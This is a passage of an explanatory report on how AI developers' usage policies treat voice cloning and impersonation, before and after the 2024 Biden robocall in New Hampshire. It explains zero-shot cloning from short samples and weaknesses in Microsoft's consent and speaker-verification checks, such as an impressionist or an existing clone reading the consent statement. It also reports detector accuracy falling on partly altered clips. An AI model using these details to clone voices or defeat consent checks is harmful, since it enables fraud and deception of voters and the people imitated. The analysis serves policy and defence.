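# Voice cloning and impersonation rules in AI usage policies, before and after the audio deepfakes of 2024

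## What a usage policy is and how voice cloning works

Voice cloning generates new speech that sounds like a particular real person, usually from a short recording of them. In January 2024, a robocall using a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay home from the state's primary. In the following years, AI developers wrote more specific rules on copying voices. Judging how much of that change the call explains requires comparing the uses developers prohibited before and after it.

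### The list and the contract behind it

A usage policy is a developer's binding list of what users may not do with its models. Companies publish these lists under names such as acceptable use policy, prohibited use policy and usage guidelines. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, treats them all as one kind of document. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks.

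The list of restrictions is binding because the developer ties it to a contract, and developers do this in different places. Google and Stability AI publish a separate policy that covers all their models. Midjourney, Perplexity and ElevenLabs (a company that sells synthetic speech) wrote their restrictions into their general terms of service. Meta put its list into the licence of Llama 2, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's servers. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a comparison of 16 company policies from nine developers, separates platform-wide policies from model-specific ones because a developer has no platform through which to police a model that runs on somebody else's computer.

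According to *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, a position paper on AI licences, providers traditionally used their terms to comply with the law, limit legal risk and protect intellectual property, but only some AI providers have since added clauses on how people use the product.

The contract binds whoever accepted it, either the user or the company that builds on the model. The people who most need protection from a cloned voice are the person it imitates and the person who hears it, and normally neither has accepted the contract. They can report the user to the developer, which can then restrict or close the account. Klyman argues that usage policies shift responsibility from developer to user, citing Meta's Llama licences, which require the user to indemnify Meta against third-party claims. Outsiders know little about enforcement. Google disclosed in a 2024 transparency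 report that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

Usage policies set rules for users, while what Klyman calls "model behavior policies" set rules for how the model itself should respond. Developers apply the latter through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it, or through a classifier that filters its output. These measures often follow the usage policy closely. For example, the risks that Meta said it trained Llama 2 to avoid correspond to the list in the Llama 2 licence. But many developers also train their models to be polite, even though users don't break a contract by generating something rude.

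OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes both a usage policy and a technical restriction. Partners testing Voice Engine, OpenAI's voice-cloning model, had to agree to rules about whose voice they could copy, though they could still break those rules. For GPT-4o, a model that produces audio directly, OpenAI restricted the output to a few preset voices from professional actors, so users had no cloning feature to misuse, at least as OpenAI designed it.

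### Named prohibitions and catch-all clauses

Some clauses ban specific acts, such as writing malware or impersonating someone. A catch-all clause bans a broad category, such as illegal or harmful use, and so covers acts the policy does not name. All 30 developers in Klyman's survey prohibited content that violates the law. Anyone who used one of their models to defraud a bank in a customer's cloned voice therefore breached the developer's policy, whether or not it mentioned voices.

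The lack of a voice clause never meant that a policy permitted voice cloning. Klyman points out that catch-all clauses make a policy more adaptable, since they link it to laws that may change. But where the law lets people copy a stranger's voice, a ban on unlawful content does not stop them, even if the speaker objects, unless another clause addresses that objection. Naming voice cloning in a policy also affects what developers do to prevent it. Klyman argues that developers are less likely to spend money on training their models to refuse a use when there is no strong norm against it, and that they lack the data to build filters for the less common prohibitions.

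### Thirty policies in April 2024

Klyman's survey is the best available record of these lists shortly after the robocall. He last updated its table of policies on 18 April 2024. The table is a historical snapshot, because several policies changed significantly even while he was writing the first version.

He started from an existing catalogue of foundation model developers. For each one, he looked for content restrictions in the terms of service, then in the licence of its flagship model, then in any separate document that either of these referred to. He read every policy line by line and added each distinct prohibited use to a common list. On a second pass, he marked which entries each policy contained, producing a grid of 30 developers by 127 restrictions.

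A policy scored a one only if its language was nearly identical to the category, and each prohibition received a single code. A zero therefore shows only that certain words were absent, and the developer may still have prohibited the act. For example, a policy with a broad ban on deceptive content could score zero on impersonation while covering most of it.

Misinformation or disinformation appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, the same number as harassment and abuse. Privacy, discrimination and child sexual abuse material each appeared in 21. Klyman takes the frequency of misinformation bans as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm. He lists impersonation and disinformation as examples of deceptive content that developers commonly prohibit. Only nine policies banned political content such as campaigning or lobbying. The lists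 also varied in length. Anthropic's contained 69 of the 127 restrictions, OpenAI's 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates 6.

What the developers' models produced is probably the most useful part of the survey here.

| Output of the developer's flagship model | Developers |
|---|---|
| Language | 20 |
| Multimodal (more than one medium) | 4 |
| Image | 3 |
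| Video | 2 |
| Audio | 1 |

The line between language and multimodal developers is a little blurry, since Klyman's blog post of 8 April had counted 19 language developers and 5 multimodal ones. ElevenLabs was the only audio developer. Klyman pointed to a clause in its terms against attempts to "trick or mislead us or other users", especially to obtain passwords, and suggested that voice-cloning scams might be the reason for it. He found no explicit ban on political content in those terms, three months after the Biden call.

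Klyman's sample provides a good deal of evidence about how the makers of text models wrote their rules, but it includes only one audio company, so it provides almost no evidence about the speech industry. The figures cannot show whether firms that sold synthetic voices already asked for the speaker's permission.

### From a recording to a clone

*Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025), a survey of the research, defines cloning as replicating a specific person's voice with a text-to-speech system. An ordinary text-to-speech system reads text aloud in a stock voice, usually in three stages. A text-analysis module writes out numbers and abbreviations in full, converts letters into units of sound and predicts where the stress falls. An acoustic model turns the result into acoustic features, including rhythm, intonation and timbre, the quality that distinguishes one person's voice from another's.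 A vocoder then converts those features into a sound wave.

Cloning adds a second input. As Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), in *Not My Voice!*, describe it, the written text supplies the words and a speech sample supplies the identity of the speaker. (In a related technique, voice conversion, the first input is also speech: one person talks and the system gives the words another person's voice.)

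To use the sample, many systems rely on a speaker encoder. This is a neural network that converts a clip into a list of numbers, the speaker embedding, which captures how the voice sounds. *Expressive Neural Voice Cloning* (2021) gives a simple recipe for several clips of one person. If E(xᵢ) is the encoder's output for clip number i, and there are n clips, then

m = (1/n) · Σ E(xᵢ), and e = m / ‖m‖

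The system averages the encoder's outputs and scales the average to length one to get the embedding, e. Nobody has to transcribe the clips, because the encoder works on the sound itself. The speech model then receives e and the text the user types. In *Zero-Shot Long-Form Voice Cloning with Dynamic Convolution Attention*, Gorodetskii and Ozhiganov (2022) fed the encoder's output to both the synthesizer and the vocoder, and reproduced a target voice from a few seconds of speech.

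Other designs clone voices by different methods. VALL-E, which Azzuni and El Saddik discuss, represents audio as discrete units and generates more of them much as a language model generates words, using the speaker's clip as a prompt. OpenAI's Voice Engine takes a 15-second sample and its transcript. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until the output is close to how that speaker would have said the new text.

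### What short samples changed

The older way to copy a voice, which Azzuni and El Saddik call speaker adaptation, was to continue training the model on recordings of the person. Each new voice needs its own training run, and the version tested in *Expressive Neural Voice Cloning* also needed transcribed recordings. Earlier work cited in that paper had found that such training significantly improved the likeness.

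Zero-shot cloning skips the extra training. The model has learned from many speakers how voices differ, and it applies that knowledge to a new speaker. *DS-TTS* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as synthesizing speech from a single audio sample of a speaker who was not in the training data. Azzuni and El Saddik use a separate term, few-shot cloning, for adaptation using between a few seconds and five minutes of audio.

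Once 15 to 60 seconds of speech was enough to clone a voice, the speaker's cooperation was no longer a practical requirement. Making a good synthetic voice of a private individual used to require recording that person for a while, which more or less meant asking permission. Now a voicemail greeting or a social media clip can be enough. The sample length matters much less for a president, because hours of his speech were always public, but cloning his voice no longer requires a training run or the skill to manage one. Hutiri and colleagues also observe that the technical barriers to using speech generators are falling while the generators' capabilities rise.

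The change also affected when a company can intervene. If each voice needs its own training run, staff can review the job before any clone exists. A zero-shot model creates the clone when the user uploads a clip and types a sentence, so any check on the speaker's permission has to happen at the upload.

OpenAI's Voice Engine, which could already copy a voice from a short clip, also powered the six preset voices that the company offered to software developers from November 2023. Each preset voice came from a 15-second sample by a professional actor. Letting customers supply their own clips, instead of OpenAI choosing them, would have been enough to turn this stock-voice product into a cloning product.

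### Four things a voice rule can regulate

A rule about cloned voices can apply to making the clone, using it to deceive people, cloning a speaker without consent, or not telling listeners that the voice is cloned. These occur separately more often than one might expect.

| What the rule regulates | An act that breaks it | An act it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Making the clone | Uploading a candidate's speech to a service that refuses candidates' voices, whatever the purpose | Broadcasting a clone that someone made elsewhere |
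| Deceptive use (an impersonation clause) | Phoning a bank in a customer's cloned voice | A parody that nobody could take for the real person |
| Missing consent (a consent clause) | Selling an audiobook in an actor's cloned voice without asking her, even with a label on the cover | A clone that the actor approved, passed off as a live reading |
| Silence towards listeners (a disclosure duty) | Airing an approved clone as if it were a recording | Copying a stranger's voice and labelling the result as synthetic |

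Hutiri and colleagues collected 35 reported incidents from 2019 to 2023 in which they could trace harm to speech generation. They object to an earlier taxonomy that classed impersonation as fraud, because people also imitate voices to troll, to sway elections or to divide the public. They want to separate impersonation from identity theft, copyright theft and violations of the right of publicity, which is a person's legal control over commercial use of their identity. A clause that forbids impersonation only "for fraud" would not cover many of the incidents they collected.

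Two of their examples test the consent clause. In the first, a series of hoax emergency calls in the United States, anonymous callers used synthetic voices to send police to schools, hospitals and private homes. If such a voice imitates no particular person, nobody's consent is needed, and only a rule on deception or disclosure applies. In the second, a social media channel generated the voices of murdered children narrating their own deaths. Viewers may well have understood that the voices were artificial, but the children could not consent, and a clause that requires "the speaker's permission" does not settle whether a parent may give it for them.

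Developers often combine several of these objects in one sentence. OpenAI's partners for Voice Engine agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent, to obtain explicit approval from the original speaker, and to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. The first term allows impersonation with consent, so the duty to disclose is what protects the listener. The general list in a November 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* groups impersonation with "deceit, fraud, scams, spam", under a heading about manipulating and deceiving people. That entry does not mention voices, and it treats impersonation as a wrong done to the audience.

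## Speech developers that required consent before 2024

By February 2021, almost three years before the Biden robocall, Microsoft required customers to get a speaker's written permission before cloning their voice and banned cloning politicians' voices. Other speech developers foresaw the same harms but handled them differently, and some never asked for consent.

### A warning in 2017 and a fraud in 2019

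Lyrebird, a start-up run by researchers from the University of Montreal, announced in April 2017 that it could copy a voice from a one-minute recording. Adobe's Project VoCo needed 20 minutes (The Next Web, 2017). Lyrebird demonstrated its software with a conversation between synthetic versions of Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Sophos noted that the fake Obama said the team would offer the technology to anyone.

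Lyrebird also published a short ethics statement, in which it pointed out that many countries treat voice recordings as strong evidence and that its software made recordings easy to manipulate. It listed possible consequences including "misleading diplomats", fraud and other kinds of identity theft, as quoted in Neowin's *Lyrebird is launching an API to copy anyone's voice*. Its remedy was to make the technology available to everyone, so that people would learn that voices could be copied.

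Publicity of this kind might help a judge who has weeks to examine a recording, but it does much less for somebody who gets an urgent phone call, and nothing for the person whose voice was copied. Scientific American described Lyrebird's 2017 statement as essentially a warning, which seems right, since the passages that journalists quoted contain no promise to ask speakers for permission. The statement is good evidence that developers foresaw identity fraud, but it isn't an early consent clause. Lyrebird later became the AI research division of Descript, an audio-editing company, according to Speech Technology's *Safety and Ethical Concerns Loom Large in Voice Cloning*.

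In August 2019, two years after the warning, the Wall Street Journal reported a case that fitted it. That March, a caller who sounded like the chief executive of a German energy company had told the head of its British subsidiary to pay a supplier in Hungary, and he sent €220,000. The newspaper's source was the insurer Euler Hermes, which did not name the company.

The evidence that the payment was made is much stronger than the evidence that the voice was cloned. The victim recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his speech, but a good human mimic could have reproduced both. The insurer believed that the caller had used AI software, but the public account included no recording or forensic analysis that would let others check this. Newspapers still reported the danger just before Microsoft opened its own voice-cloning service to customers, though there is no evidence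 that the story shaped Microsoft's rules.

### Microsoft's custom voice service

Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice trains a synthetic voice on recordings of one speaker. Microsoft sells it through Azure, its cloud platform, to companies that want their own voice for a chatbot, audiobook or public announcement. Liao (2021), in *Build a natural custom voice for your brand*, dates the preview to September 2019 and the general release to 4 February 2021.

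At that time, making a good custom voice still required the speaker's cooperation. Older systems needed 10,000 or more recorded lines, and Microsoft advertised that its system took a tenth of the usual effort. When AT&T commissioned a talking Bugs Bunny for a shop in Dallas, an approved voice actor recorded about 2,000 phrases and lines in a studio. A customer who already had an actor in the studio could easily ask for one more sentence, so the consent procedure probably added very little work for honest customers.

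Microsoft explained in *Are you talking to me?*, a feature article about the launch, that "general availability" meant the service was ready for production, but customers still had to apply to use it. Microsoft's later terms, *Limited Access*, admitted only companies that worked directly with a Microsoft account team and limited each voice to uses that Microsoft had approved.

An application process keeps out anonymous users and gives Microsoft somebody to hold responsible. But when Microsoft approves a stated purpose, it still knows little about what the customer will later type into the system. Companies already using the service on 21 June 2022 also had until 30 June 2023 to register a use and get approval.

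Microsoft required customers to get explicit written permission from the "voice talent", its term for the person whose voice is recorded. Its later terms also required customers to give that person a document explaining the technology in advance. Microsoft relied on the customer's word for all of this. If a customer lied, Microsoft had grounds to cut off the customer's access, but it could not detect the lie from the promise alone.

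Microsoft required the recording script to include a set sentence, which gave it some evidence of consent directly from the speaker. In the wording Liao published, the speaker gives their first and last name and says they are "aware that recordings of my voice will be used by" a company they name "to create and use a synthetic version of my voice". OpenAI later used a consent recording too.

Naming the company ties the statement to one customer, so another business that obtained the recording could not easily use it as proof of permission. However, the speaker only says that they are aware of the cloning, and the agreement itself is in the written permission. The statement also leaves out what the synthetic voice may say, how long the company may use it and whether the speaker can withdraw. An actor who agreed to voice an insurance chatbot would read the same words as one who had sold all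 rights to their voice.

Microsoft then compared the statement with the training audio using speaker verification, software that estimates whether two recordings come from the same person. Liao wrote that Microsoft "will" do this, and according to the feature article, the check came before training could begin. In the later terms, Microsoft only "reserves the right" to do it.

The comparison seems the strongest part of the procedure. It prevents a customer from uploading a celebrity's interviews and having an employee read the consent statement. It does not require identifying the speaker, because even if the speaker gives a false name, the system clones only the voice of the person who read the statement.

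However, matching voices cannot show that the speaker understood the contract or signed it freely. A skilled impressionist would also pass, because they could truthfully consent to the cloning of their imitation of someone else's voice. Someone who already had a clone from another service could use it to read the statement, and the test Microsoft described checks whether two voices match, not whether either is synthetic.

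Customers had to tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI work on these services, said the disclosure had to be noticeable and not "buried in terms" when the context did not make it obvious. Disclosure depended on the customer, however, and a label inside an app does not stay with a clip that someone records and forwards. At launch, Bird's team was still working on a watermark, a signal embedded in the audio that would identify it as Microsoft's.

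### The ban on politicians' voices

Microsoft's code of conduct banned using its speech service to simulate the voices of politicians or government officials, "even with their consent". *Digital speech gets neural overhaul* (Wright, 2021), a trade press article, quoted the ban on 12 February 2021, which helps date the rule because Microsoft updates its codes over time. A robocall in a cloned president's voice, like the New Hampshire one made three years later, would have broken this rule.

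The ban seems designed to protect the public, since it applies even to politicians who would consent. Microsoft promoted the service to people with speech impairments who wanted a synthetic voice that sounded like their own, but the ban, read literally, would deny this to a senator who was losing her voice to illness.

Judging by its published rules, Microsoft enforced the ban through the application review and the contract. The rules do not describe a blocked-voice list, meaning a list used to check each upload against the voices of known politicians. Such a list matters more when thousands of strangers can upload clips than when a company has to explain its plans to an account team first.

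### Personal voice and the rules in 2026

Microsoft's personal voice feature lets the users of a customer's app clone their own voices. These users are not hired actors, and Microsoft's account team never meets them, so an April 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* contains much more detailed rules for apps offered to the public.

Each user could clone only their own voice. They had to record the training audio inside the app, and the customer had to use technical controls to block existing recordings. The app also had to generate a new script for every training session. This makes impersonation harder, because someone with another person's voicemails is unlikely to have a recording of the right sentences. Users still recorded the set statement, and they could remove their voice at any time.

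That copy dates from three months after the robocall, so it does not prove that the personal voice rules came first. Evidence from February 2021 shows that the main rules on custom voices did predate the robocall. In February 2025, Microsoft merged its speech code with two others into a single code for its enterprise AI services. It revised the combined code that April.

| Rule | Documented by February 2021 | In the 2025 code and 2026 instructions |
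|---|---|---|
| Access to custom voice | Application and approval | Application and approval |
| Speaker's agreement | Written permission and spoken statement | Explicit consent and the same spoken statement |
| Check on the speaker | Microsoft compares the statement with the training audio | Microsoft compares the statement with the training audio |
| Politicians' voices | Banned in custom voice, even with consent | Banned across enterprise AI services, even with consent |
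| Telling listeners | Customers disclose that the voice is synthetic | Customers disclose AI-generated output, including voices |
| Clones made by an app's users | No rule documented this early | Own voice only, with no existing recordings as training audio |

The rule on unsolicited phone calls and bulk messages became narrower. The April 2024 copy banned customers from using the service for any of them, but the 2025 code mentions them only as a way of deceiving or manipulating people. A company that makes cold calls in a properly labelled synthetic voice therefore no longer seems to break that clause, though it may well break the law.

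Microsoft has otherwise kept its procedure for custom voices. In May 2026, Srilakshmi C (2026), a Microsoft moderator, told a customer that Custom Neural Voice still required the company's review and approval. Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* still requires the consent recording before training.

Microsoft has the same requirement for personal voice, but its instructions let customers upload the statement as a prerecorded file or link to one. This doesn't conflict with the ban on existing recordings, which applies to the training audio. But a fixed sentence that anyone can look up is easier to fake than a script that changes every time.

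### Research models: VALL-E and Voicebox

While Microsoft was checking consent statements, its researchers reduced the amount of speech needed to clone a voice to three seconds. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, January 2023) introduced VALL-E, a model trained on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 speakers. All the tests used speakers who were not in the training data.

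Withholding the speaker's clip from the first stage of the model reduced the speaker similarity score from 0.585 to 0.236. In a listening test with 60 speakers, listeners rated the output about as natural as real recordings but less like the speaker.

Wang and colleagues named two risks in the paper's short paragraph on misuse: "spoofing voice identification" and impersonating a specific speaker. The first is a problem for any consent procedure that relies on comparing voices. They suggested that someone could build a detector for VALL-E's output and promised to follow Microsoft's AI principles in later development, but they did not mention the speaker's approval.

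Microsoft's *VALL-E Family*, an undated project page, recommends that a version for real-world use include a protocol to make sure the speaker approves. The follow-up paper, *VALL-E 2*, makes the same recommendation and came out in June 2024, five months after the robocall. The 2023 paper has no consent rule. The robocall is unlikely to have inspired the recommendation, because Microsoft had demanded consent from its paying customers since 2021.

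In both later texts, the researchers also wrote that they had assumed in their experiments that the user agreed to be the target speaker. The VALL-E test clips came from existing speech datasets, so no user was present to agree. Microsoft had no plans to put VALL-E 2 into a product or open it to the public, but it openly released a later speech model, VibeVoice.

Meta similarly kept Voicebox and its code private when it announced the model in June 2023, citing the risk of misuse. Voicebox fills in missing stretches of a recording, so besides cloning a voice it can replace a few words in genuine speech. In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) acknowledged the risk of a model that could speak in the style of "arbitrary people". In response, they presented a detector, which they tested in two ways.

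Le and colleagues first tested the classifier on original recordings and Voicebox's output, and it told them apart every time. But it also easily detected real recordings that had only been converted into acoustic features and back into sound, so they concluded that it was probably picking up traces of the vocoder.

They then ran a harder test, comparing Voicebox's output with real speech that had gone through the same kind of conversion. Accuracy was 90.7% when Voicebox had replaced 90% of the speech sounds in a clip, 80.9% when it had replaced half, and 70.4% when it had replaced 30%. At 30%, the detector missed almost a third of the altered clips. The researchers attributed this to averaging scores across a whole clip, most of which was genuine. But such a detector needs to catch forgeries that change only one phrase in a real recording.

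Keeping a model private is a stronger control than any clause, because nobody can misuse a model they can't run. But others can still rebuild the system from a published description. Le and colleagues themselves reimplemented VALL-E to compare its speed with Voicebox's. That is far from running a cloning service, but it shows that the method was available to a capable team within months.

### The speaker as a visible party

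These developers disagreed about what to do, but they were all building systems to reproduce voices. Each system needed a recording of a speaker, who was often not the user. The developers could hardly explain their systems without mentioning the speaker, so it was natural to ask whether the speaker had agreed. Microsoft went furthest, perhaps because its service already had a "voice talent" role, to which it could attach a permission form, a spoken statement and a test of whether the voices matched.

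## The New Hampshire robocall and the official response

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a robocalling company placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters that played a message in a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice. The most detailed account is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls in the United States. FCC investigators obtained emails, texts and call records from the people involved and interviewed the man who had commissioned the calls.

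### From script to phone call in three days

That man was Steve Kramer, a political consultant. He had worked for Dean Phillips, a rival of Biden's for the Democratic nomination, but Kramer said Phillips's campaign knew nothing about the calls.

On Friday 19 January, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to prepare about 25,000 calls for Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew how to use AI tools. The FCC withheld the acquaintance's name, but Paul Carpenter, a magician living in New Orleans, told NBC News in February that he was the acquaintance. Carpenter sent back two versions of the recording at 10:13, and Kramer's father paid him $150 that day.

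The script included "What a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's. It asked Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", although people who voted in the primary could vote again in November. The script never named the speaker, leaving listeners to identify him by voice and vocabulary alone, so a rule against using a false name would not have covered this impersonation.

Kramer also spoofed the caller ID to show the phone number of the treasurer of a political committee, which was urging Democrats to write in Biden's name because he was not on the ballot. He found the number in the committee's public filings. The Washington Post identified the treasurer as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Kramer told investigators that people are more likely to answer a call from their own state. Voice Broadcasting added a final sentence, not in the Biden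 voice, telling people to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. People began calling her while she was out at dinner.

The figure of 9,581 comes from the records of Life Corporation, whose equipment Voice Broadcasting used. It replaced a call-monitoring service's early estimate of 5,000 to 25,000. It counts calls placed, and nobody knows how many people listened to the message or stayed at home because of it. Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer denied suppressing turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. But we can infer very little from Biden's margin about how many of his supporters didn't vote.

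### How investigators found the caller, and how the software came out

*Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024), from the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office, describes how officials traced the calls through the telephone network. The office asked the Industry Traceback Group, a telecoms consortium, to follow the calls back from one phone company to the next. The trace led to Lingo Telecom, the first carrier to handle many of the calls, and then to Life Corporation. Life answered an FCC subpoena on 7 February, and its answers linked the calls to Kramer, apparently more than two weeks before the press named him.

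A traceback identifies who sent a call but not which program made the recording. The evidence that ElevenLabs' software was used came from outside the government. Poynter reported that Pindrop, a voice-security company, had analysed the audio and found a 99% likelihood that the software had produced it. On 6 February the Attorney General's Office said it could not yet confirm such reports. Carpenter then told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs and showed its reporters how, in an interview that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

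The FCC later stated as fact that the audio came from ElevenLabs, but it cited only Pindrop and the NBC interview, not account records from the company. The conclusion still seems solid, because Pindrop reached it before the person who made the audio came forward, and the two had no obvious reason to agree. ElevenLabs banned the account responsible and later wrote new rules.

Other well-known details depend on what the participants told reporters:

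| Detail | What participants said | What the official record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make the audio | Under 20 minutes (Carpenter); under 30 (Kramer) | 76 minutes between the email with the script and the email with the audio |
| Cost of the software | $1 (Carpenter) | Nothing |
| Payment | $150 | Payment records totalling $150 |
| Kramer's motive | To warn the country about AI | The FCC found that he intended to deceive voters |
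| Carpenter's knowledge | He thought that Kramer worked for Biden | Kramer also said that Carpenter did not know how he would use the audio |

The emails set an upper limit on the time, and both men's estimates fall within it. Even if a convincing copy of the president's voice took 76 minutes and $150 to make, almost anyone could have made one. FCC commissioner Geoffrey Starks made much the same point in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024).

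Kramer's motive is harder to judge. He told reporters he was frustrated by slow regulation and had made a New Year's resolution to do something about it. According to Fortune (2024), he said he had planned to keep quiet until after the South Carolina primary, but Carpenter went to the press first. On the morning after the calls, Kramer texted Carpenter a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh", and Carpenter says Kramer asked him to delete their emails. A staged warning might need some secrecy at first, so this doesn't disprove his story. But the people who answered the calls got a false instruction about voting, and nobody told them it was a demonstration.

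Carpenter's account matters more for the question of consent. According to Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024), Kramer had previously hired him to copy the voice of Senator Lindsey Graham. Carpenter said that Kramer pitched the Biden job as a way to save the candidate a trip to a recording studio. If that is true, Kramer led Carpenter to believe that he had Biden's permission. A form asking Carpenter to confirm permission might not have stopped him, but a consent recording like the one Microsoft required would have, since Biden would have had to read the statement himself.

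### Three fakes whose makers used unknown tools

The New Hampshire case is unusual because the public learned which service had produced the voice. In three other prominent cases from the same months, that never became clear.

Days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Both said it was fake. It circulated during the pre-election quiet period, when Slovak legal limits on campaigning made it harder to answer.

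In November 2023, social media users shared a clip in which London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, seemed to disparage Remembrance weekend and put a pro-Palestinian march ahead of it. Khan said the clip had nearly caused serious disorder. The Metropolitan Police concluded that it was not a criminal offence.

The third case involved a high school principal in Pikesville, Maryland, rather than a politician. In January 2024, people there heard a recording in which the principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Police charged the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, with faking it. They said he had searched for OpenAI tools on the school's network, but this does not show which program generated the voice, and OpenAI did not offer voice cloning to the public at the time. In April 2025, without admitting guilt, he accepted a conviction for disturbing school operations, and a judge sentenced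 him to four months in jail.

A developer can close an account over a recording only if it can trace the recording to that account. It may be able to do this with its own logs or a watermark, but often it will need an outside analyst to trace the recording or the person who made it to admit it. Developers also had earlier political audio deepfakes to learn from before the robocall, including the Slovak and London fakes.

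### Who was bound by which rule

Carpenter was the only participant known to have used ElevenLabs for the robocall, so the company's terms applied to him but not to the man who wrote the script. The other participants were subject to other rules or had not agreed to any.

| Party | Part in the events | Rules that applied |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Carpenter | Made the recording | ElevenLabs' terms, which he accepted as a user |
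| Steve Kramer | Wrote the script, chose the caller ID and ordered the calls | Federal and state laws on telephone calls and elections |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation | Placed the calls | The same laws, and Life's agreement with Lingo |
| Lingo Telecom | Carried many of the calls | FCC rules on verifying caller ID |
| Joe Biden | Had his voice copied | No contract with anyone involved |
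| The voters and Kathy Sullivan | Received the calls or the complaints | No contract, though voters could sue under the laws on robocalls |

"I created the gun. I didn't shoot it," Carpenter told the Associated Press. A usage policy applies when the audio is created, before anyone distributes it. But by the time ElevenLabs could close Carpenter's account, the calls had already gone out. Kramer, who had hired Carpenter, had no account to close and could have hired somebody else or used another service.

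A rule that applies to the user can still cover a client's plans if it forbids making voice clones for others to use deceptively. To enforce it in advance, the developer would have to recognise the voice or read the script. Biden's voice was easy to recognise, and the script contained an explicit request not to vote on Tuesday. A service that checked for either could have refused the job without knowing about Kramer's involvement.

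### The FCC's ruling and its fines

On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC confirmed in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. This federal law already restricted calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice".

The FCC announced in its headline that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. JD Supra pointed out that this was an overstatement, because callers may still use such voices if they meet the law's existing conditions, mainly that the person called has agreed in advance. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), telemarketers need this agreement in writing unless an exemption applies, and the restrictions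 hold even when a live agent controls the artificial voice.

The ruling changed little for a call like Kramer's, because his message was a recording and the law already covered prerecorded voices, whether or not a computer had generated them. The FCC had opened its inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, so the events in New Hampshire probably sped up the ruling but were not its only cause.

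This law requires consent from the listener. Without the voters' agreement to receive them, the calls would have been unlawful even if Biden had given permission, while a caller whose recipients had all agreed could play them a stranger's cloned voice without breaking this rule. A developer's consent clause protects the person whose voice is cloned. A company that copied the FCC's rule into its usage policy instead would leave that person unprotected.

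The ruling imposed no duty on the companies that make voice software. The FCC proposed further rules on AI-generated calls in August 2024. It was still developing them when Donald Trump won the presidency, and it has since shown signs of loosening regulation, according to the Associated Press article *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, although the fine was for the false caller ID. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids callers to transmit misleading caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm. The FCC said that a violation does not depend on what the caller says, and it treated the cloned voice as further evidence of Kramer's intent. It started from $1,000 per call, doubled this because the conduct was deliberate, egregious and harmful, and multiplied it by the 3,000 calls that its staff had checked:

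$1,000 × 2 × 3,000 = $6,000,000

The largest penalty in the case would not have applied if Kramer had played the same recording from his own number. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) noted that the FCC accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of breaking the robocall law it had just interpreted.

Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first proposed. American phone companies attach a rating to each call to show how much they know about the caller. The top rating means the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the displayed number. According to the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo gave this rating to 3,978 of the calls. It had relied on a certificate in which Life Corporation promised to identify its own customers and verify their numbers, on past research into Life, and on 16 years of Life's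 call traffic. It did not separately check whether Life's customer could use Sullivan's number.

The FCC's settlement required Lingo to check its customers more strictly. Voice services that take a user's word that the speaker has given permission have the same weakness, but the FCC's ruling on AI voices did not require comparable checks from ElevenLabs.

### An acquittal and a civil judgment

New Hampshire prosecutors combined charges from several counties into one trial, where Kramer faced 11 counts of voter suppression, a felony, and 11 of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all 22 on 13 June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

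Kramer had admitted ordering the calls. He testified that he meant them as a warning about AI and argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional place in the calendar, and the state had voted early anyway. The verdict does not show which argument persuaded the jury. It shows that a prosecution can fail even when the defendant admits the central facts, but it does not establish that cloning a politician's voice is lawful in general.

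This is a problem for a usage policy that bans only unlawful impersonation, because the developer would have to decide whether the user had broken the law. In this case, the police, prosecutors and a jury took 17 months to reach an answer that many people would not have predicted. If the policy instead bans imitating a real person in order to deceive, the developer can act on the recording and how it was used.

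The civil case had the opposite outcome. In March 2024, the League of Women Voters, a group that promotes voting, joined its New Hampshire branch and three people who had received the call in suing Kramer, Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting. Neither Carpenter nor ElevenLabs was a defendant.

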